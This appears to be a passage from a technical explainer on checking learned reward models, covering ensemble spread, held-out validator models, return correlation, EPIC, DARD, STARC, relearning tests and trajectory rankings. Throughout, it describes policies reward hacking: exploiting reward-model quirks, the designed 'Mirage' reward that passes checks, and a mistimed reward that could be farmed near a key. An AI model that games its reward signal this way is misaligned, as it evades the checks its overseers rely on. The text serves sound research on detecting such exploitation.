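| Two similar questions in reply to a request for a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| The labeller preferred a refusal to the disclosure of a singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

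The spread is smallest for the pair with the least clear preference and largest for the pair whose label is most obviously right. Across the training data, the spread followed a U shape. A developer who discarded the pairs with the widest spread would lose many of the clearest labels.

Houliston and colleagues used the spread to adjust how much each answer counted when they trained a language model directly on the comparisons. Their best version raised the average score on 500 test prompts from about 0.00 to 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. But the same ensemble produced both the spreads and the scores, so the improvement may partly reflect the ensemble's errors.

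A low mean difference shows only that a label goes against the general pattern. The label may reflect a minority view rather than a mistake, and GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases. Sending the lowest-scoring pairs back to people is therefore safer than reversing their labels automatically. Wrong labels are harder to find in training data that the models have partly memorised. Averaging each pair's difference over only the ensemble members that weren't trained on that pair avoids this.

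Developers should never use an ensemble to correct the test labels that they will judge it by. If the ensemble agrees with the labels on 66% of the test pairs, and a developer reverses the 20% of labels that it contradicts most strongly, its measured accuracy rises to 86%, although no reward model has changed.

### A second reward model as a check on the policy

A developer can also keep one reward model out of policy training and use it only to score the policy's outputs. If the policy has learned to exploit quirks of the reward model it trains against, the held-out model's score should rise more slowly than that model's score or start to fall.

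Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who collected HH-RLHF, split the preference data into two non-overlapping parts and trained a reward model on each. Bai's team used one model to train the policy and the other to measure the results. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point.

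Training the second model on held-out labels produces a judge that can score any number of new outputs. A typical test set would be too small to train it, given that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. At 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling of the training labels, a team with 50,000 labels could use 10,000 for the judge and lose only 0.35 points of accuracy in the main reward model. The judge would be about 2.2 points less accurate than the model it checks.

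One proposal avoids holding out labels by training several validators on the same labels as the main reward model, with different starting points, sizes or architectures. When most validators score the policy's latest outputs poorly, the developer returns to an earlier copy of the policy or restarts the run. The reasoning is that all the models should learn the main pattern in the labels, but each has its own weaknesses on unusual inputs, so an exploit that works on one should fail on the others.

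Eisenstein and colleagues' results indicate how much inflation such validators would catch. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The gain was 1.96 when scored by reward models from the same pretrained version and 1.68 when scored by models from other versions. All the models had trained on the same labels. Validators that differed only in the last stage of training therefore exposed 0.25 points of inflation, less than half the 0.53 points exposed by those with separate pretraining.

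The true inflation was probably greater, because validators trained on the same labels also learn the same labelling mistakes. For a more independent check, the team used PaLM 2, a large language model that had not been trained on these labels. In reinforcement learning, it revealed more reward hacking than their large T5 judge, which had been trained on them. The shared labels may not fully explain this difference, because the two models also differed in other ways.

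Splitting the labels removes that source of shared error but leaves others. Bai and colleagues' two reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the experiment therefore understated reward hacking. The two sets of labels also came from one collection effort, so if its labellers tended to overrate confident answers, both reward models would learn to do so.

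With a small pool, it is more practical to train the validators on the same labels as the reward model, preferably using base models from different developers. With tens of thousands of labels, it is worth setting some aside to train a separate judge, because the reward model loses little. In both cases, the protection weakens each time the developer discards a policy because the validators scored it badly, since the surviving policy fits the validators a little better. Repeated tuning against a validation split makes it less reliable in the same way.

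### Which jobs an ensemble can take over

A team cannot tune the training of an ensemble's members using the spread in their scores. If it chose the regularization penalty that made the spread smallest, the penalty would be so strong that every member gave every output the same score, and the reward models would be useless. Eisenstein and colleagues still used a validation set to choose when to stop training each of their reward models.

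An ensemble can partly replace choosing between candidates. A developer with five similar reward models can average them instead of picking one, and in the experiments above the average was better than a typical member. This assumes that the candidates are about equally good. If one was trained on a bad batch of labels, including it may make the average worse, and the team needs trusted labels to discover that that model is wrong and the other four are right.

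The spread of scores across the ensemble can show that the policy has moved to outputs that the labels barely cover, but it does not measure accuracy, which a team needs to know to decide whether the reward model is fit to use. In the reinforcement learning runs of Coste and colleagues, the variance between members grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3 when the policy trained on the mean score. When the policy trained on the mean minus a penalty for variance, with noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. Because the penalty had steered the policy away from outputs on which the members disagreed, the spread could no longer serve as an independent warning. A team that wants both the penalty and an independent warning can leave one or two members out of the reward and compare their scores with the rest.

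Setting up the alarm takes no labels. The team scores 1,000 outputs from the original policy and sets the threshold at the spread that only 5% of them exceed. It then scores 500 outputs from the current policy at regular intervals. If nothing has changed, about 25 will exceed the threshold. If 100 do, the team should pause and buy labels on the current outputs. It should also buy a small random batch occasionally, even when the count stays near 25, because a fault that raises every member's score, like the preference for lists, will not set off the alarm.

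## Checking predicted return on held-out behaviour

The spread of an ensemble's scores does not show whether the scores are right. A developer who knows how well some of the behaviour did can check this without buying any comparisons. For each trajectory (a recorded stretch of behaviour) that the reward model did not train on, the developer adds up the reward the model predicts at each step and compares the total with the true return, which in a video game is the score.

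Predicted and true returns should rise and fall together, but they don't need to be equal, because comparisons don't determine the reward's scale. Rank correlation measures only how well their orders agree, while linear correlation measures how closely they fit a straight line when plotted against each other. Both range from −1 to 1.

### Five trajectories

The table shows invented returns for five trajectories and the totals that two reward models predict for them.

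| Trajectory | True return | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 9 | 40 |
| Rank correlation with true return | | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Linear correlation with true return | | 0.93 | 0.75 |

For n trajectories with no tied ranks, the rank correlation is 1 − 6S / [n(n² − 1)], where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Model X swaps B and C, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Model Y ranks all five correctly.

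Model Y is nevertheless more dangerous. Suppose the policy can either achieve D every time or take a gamble that leads to E one time in five and to A otherwise. The gamble's true average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, far below the 40 for D. Model Y predicts 8.8 for the gamble and 4 for D, so the policy would learn to gamble. Model X predicts 3.4 for the gamble and 8 for D, so the policy would choose D. A developer should therefore calculate both correlations and plot the points.

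If the policy can affect how long an episode lasts, the check should include trajectories of different lengths. When annotators only compare clips of equal length, their labels can't show whether the reward model adds a constant to every step, because the constant cancels out. A constant of 0.1 adds 10 to the predicted return of a 100-step trajectory and 100 to that of a 1,000-step one, which could teach the policy to make episodes last as long as possible.

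### True and learned reward in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues compared true and predicted reward in all nine of their Atari games. After a successful run, they froze the policy and the reward model and plotted the two rewards against each other, summed over 25 steps (1.7 seconds of play, the length of the clips that annotators compared) and over 1,000 steps (about 67 seconds). They published the plots without correlation coefficients. For synthetic labels, they chose the most successful run, so the plots probably show the reward models at their best.

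In Enduro, the reward models trained on synthetic and on human labels both aligned well with the score, especially over 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, the human-trained model missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. These errors hardly mattered over 1,000 steps. A stretch that long contains 40 clips of 25 steps, and if the errors in them are independent, their total is only about six times the error in one clip, while a steady difference in the quality of play adds up 40-fold.

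Errors that always go in the same direction add up, which is part of what went wrong in Montezuma's Revenge. Synthetic labels produced a well-aligned reward model there, but human labels did not. The annotator had marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not reduce the game score, and the policy became passive. The game was also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and those reward models were also poorly aligned.

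A low correlation with the score can mean that the reward model learned badly from the labels, or that it learned well from an annotator who wanted something other than what the score measures. Held-out labels from the same annotator would help distinguish the two, because they test the model against the annotator's wishes rather than the score.

A reward model can still be exploitable when the correlation is high. The synthetic-label reward model for Montezuma's Revenge looked good in the plots, yet a new policy exploited a frozen reward model from the same experiments. Ibarz and colleagues point to the looser fit over short intervals, which a policy can exploit if the model mistimes its rewards. For example, a model might give the reward just before the player picks up a key. The total would be right in ordinary play, but a policy could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key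 without taking it.

### How the choice of behaviour changes the result

The correlation also depends on whose behaviour the developer samples. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested this in a simulated maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They calculated the distance between returns as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the returns' linear correlation. The table converts their distances back to correlations, and its last column shows the true return of policies trained on each reward function.

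| Reward function | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.999 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.88 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −30.4 |

Training on the reward model learned from comparisons produced a nearly perfect policy, but the model's predicted returns had a correlation of only 0.74 with the true returns on expert behaviour. Expert trajectories probably all earn similar returns, so small prediction errors account for more of the variation. The model's distance from the true reward was smaller than that of the model learned from demonstrations, by a factor of 22 on random behaviour but only 1.5 on expert behaviour.

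Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to pass such tests despite being flawed. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal. The expert almost never goes there, so returns under the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated on expert behaviour, but a policy trained on the Mirage reward fails completely.

Return correlation can also be low for a good reward function. A reward function may add a bonus when the policy enters a state and subtract it when the policy leaves, which is called potential shaping. If Φ(s) is the bonus attached to state s and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long trajectory nearly all of these terms cancel, leaving −Φ of the starting state. The policy does not control where it starts,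 so its best behaviour is unchanged. But if the trajectories start in different states, their returns shift by different amounts. In one simple task, this reduced the correlation between two equivalent reward functions to about 0.37. Comparing trajectories that start in the same state avoids the problem. For a language model, this means comparing answers to the same prompt.

### Comparing the reward functions directly

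Gleave and colleagues' own method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping before it compares two reward functions. It replaces the reward for each move from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s and adding the discounted average for leaving s′ cancels any bonus attached to either state. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the linear correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

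In the maze, the EPIC distance from each learned reward model to the true reward varied by less than a factor of two between random, expert and mixed behaviour, and the models' ranking never changed. But the distance for Mirage was misleadingly small on random and expert behaviour, at 0.017 and 0.00005. Only the mixture, which went around the wall and also strayed from the direct path, exposed Mirage's fault, with a distance of 0.397. A developer who did not already know about the fault might not have sampled the places that reveal it.

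EPIC comes with a proven limit on how much true return a policy can lose by training on the wrong reward function, but the limit is too loose to be of much practical use. The comparison-trained model's distance was 0.069 on random behaviour. At that distance, the limit allows a loss larger than the total return from earning a typical reward at every step, but the model's policy lost very little.

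Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that EPIC draws the states before and after a move independently. The reward model therefore has to score impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned model has never trained on anything similar, so its scores for these moves are arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could follow, or nearly could.

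A test on a simulated robot arm compared EPIC and DARD, two measures of how far a learned reward is from the true one. Policies trained on a reward model fitted directly to reward values had an average return of 82.3, about the same as with the true reward, while those trained on a model fitted to comparisons averaged only 32.8. On random behaviour, EPIC nevertheless put the worse model slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the models correctly, with 0.064 for the worse one and 0.050 for the better one, but the gap was too small to show how differently the policies would perform. DARD also needs an accurate model of the environment, and it is sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves earn almost the same reward, as in many robotics tasks with short time steps.

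*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a later family of distances with stronger theory, proving that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss of return. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. But on a robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, the estimate for two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 when it should have been zero. The estimates still ranked four reward functions in the expected order, so a developer could use them to choose between candidates but not to decide whether one is good enough.

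### Training a new policy from scratch

In a relearning test, the developer trains a new policy from scratch on a frozen reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did, and measures the new policy's true return. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained each reward model on 2,000 synthetic comparisons of clips from a policy in training. They varied how long that policy trained between rounds of labelling and did ten runs per setting. They then trained five new policies on each finished reward model.

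More training gave the original policy higher returns but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps of training, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and could no longer guide a policy that had not yet learned to run. A return check on the original policy's behaviour would probably miss this, as would a random split of the labels.

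In a small grid world, averaging five reward models made every new policy at least as good as the original. With single reward models, almost as many new policies did much worse than the original as did much better. The single models sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in places the original policy had rarely visited, and averaging lowered these rewards. These results may not carry over to larger tasks, because the true rewards were very simple and longer training did not cause the same failure in another grid world.

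The test can also work without a known return. About 200 human comparisons of the new policy's behaviour with the original's can show whether the new policy is clearly worse. If the new policy does badly, the fault may lie in the reinforcement learning rather than the reward model. Repeating the run from several starting points reduces the risk of wrongly blaming the reward model.

### Using human rankings instead of a known return

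People can also rank whole trajectories when nobody can put a number on them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the version for pairs of trajectories as

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)],

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the predicted returns put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that are tied only in predicted return, and Y those that only the person judged tied. If a person ranked the five trajectories above by their true return, model X would agree on nine of the ten pairs and score (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

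Without ties, this coefficient is twice the held-out accuracy minus one, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Its advantage is testing predictions over long stretches of behaviour, but these take much longer to watch. Watching two 1,000-step Atari trajectories at normal speed takes over two minutes, about as long as making 33 of the short comparisons in the 2017 experiments.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, try to get more information from a few trajectory pairs. They assume that an expert with the best possible policy produced every preferred trajectory and that a single worse policy produced every rejected one. Their method has four steps:

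1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to the expert.
2. Train a starting policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift this policy towards the more valuable actions in small steps, saving a series of policies along the way. With exact calculations, each is provably better than the one before.
4. Run the saved policies, rank them by the return that the reward model predicts, and calculate the rank correlation with their known order.

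The experiments tested five reward functions of known quality on HalfCheetah, with 50 trajectories from each of the two policies, and on ten versions of DoorKey, a maze game, with five from each. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Reward function | DoorKey | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
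| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was 1.00 for the first four reward functions in both tasks, so it didn't distinguish between them. But every pair consisted of a fully trained policy and a half-trained one, which made the test easy. Comparing policies of similar quality might have separated the reward functions too.

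A constant reward scored −0.94 even though it contains no information about which policy is better. This is probably because better policies finish the maze sooner and so collect less of a positive constant. If so, a negative constant would score close to +0.94. The experiments included no reward model learned from human labels. In most projects that train on human comparisons, the preferred outputs come from the same imperfect policy as the rejected ones, which breaks the method's main assumption. Wang, Ou and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimated action values become unreliable when there are few trajectories.

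### When the true return is known

All of these checks except human rankings require the true return. A developer who could calculate that for any behaviour could train the policy on it directly and would not need a reward model. EPIC, DARD and STARC are even more demanding, because they need the true reward for individual moves. The checks are still useful in three situations.

A team can test its training procedure in a simulator with a known score before using it on a task that has no score. The team can hide the score from the reward model, train on comparisons, and then use the score to find out how many labels it needs or whether an ensemble helps. This validates the procedure but not the reward model that the team later trains on human labels, as the gap between synthetic and human labels in Montezuma's Revenge shows.

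Sometimes the true outcome can be measured, but is too expensive to measure throughout training. An engineer might need half an hour to test whether a robot's repair holds. Suppose 50 such tests cost $20 each and their results have a linear correlation of 0.6 with the predicted returns. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is then about 0.39 to 0.75. The same $1,000 would buy 1,000 human comparisons at $1 each, enough to measure the reward model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. The tests are a better use of the money when people can't see the fault, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

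Gleave and colleagues suggest using costly measurements to build one good stand-in for the true reward, then comparing all later reward models with it. If the stand-in is within an EPIC distance of 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward. The difficult part is showing that the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward.

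For text, a program can mark answers to mathematics and coding problems, as in the test by Frick and colleagues, so the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A developer can train the policy directly on the program's marks for these problems, so the check is mainly useful for a reward model that must also score qualities the program can't, such as clarity. Failure on the checkable problems is a reason to doubt the model's scores for those qualities, but success is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

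### What the check saves and what it costs

Training on every comparison instead of holding some out helps small projects most. A team with 700 comparisons and a simulator can train on all 700, while a team with 50,000 would gain almost nothing from training on the 2,000 it would otherwise hold out.

| Check | Comparisons needed | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return correlation | none | true returns for a varied sample of behaviour |
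| EPIC | none | the true reward for individual moves |
| DARD | none | the same, plus a model of the environment |
| Relearning test | none with a known return, otherwise about 200 | at least one complete training run for a new policy |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | one per pair of trajectories, or a ranking | much more viewing time per comparison |
| Wang, Ou and colleagues' method | 5 to 50 pairs in their tests | an expert policy and a simulator |

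The relearning test needs the most computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost $25, so five new policies would cost about $125, roughly the price of 17,000 of their human comparisons. For a language model, each new policy requires repeating the reinforcement learning stage, so a team would probably reserve the test for a reward model it plans to reuse with other policies.
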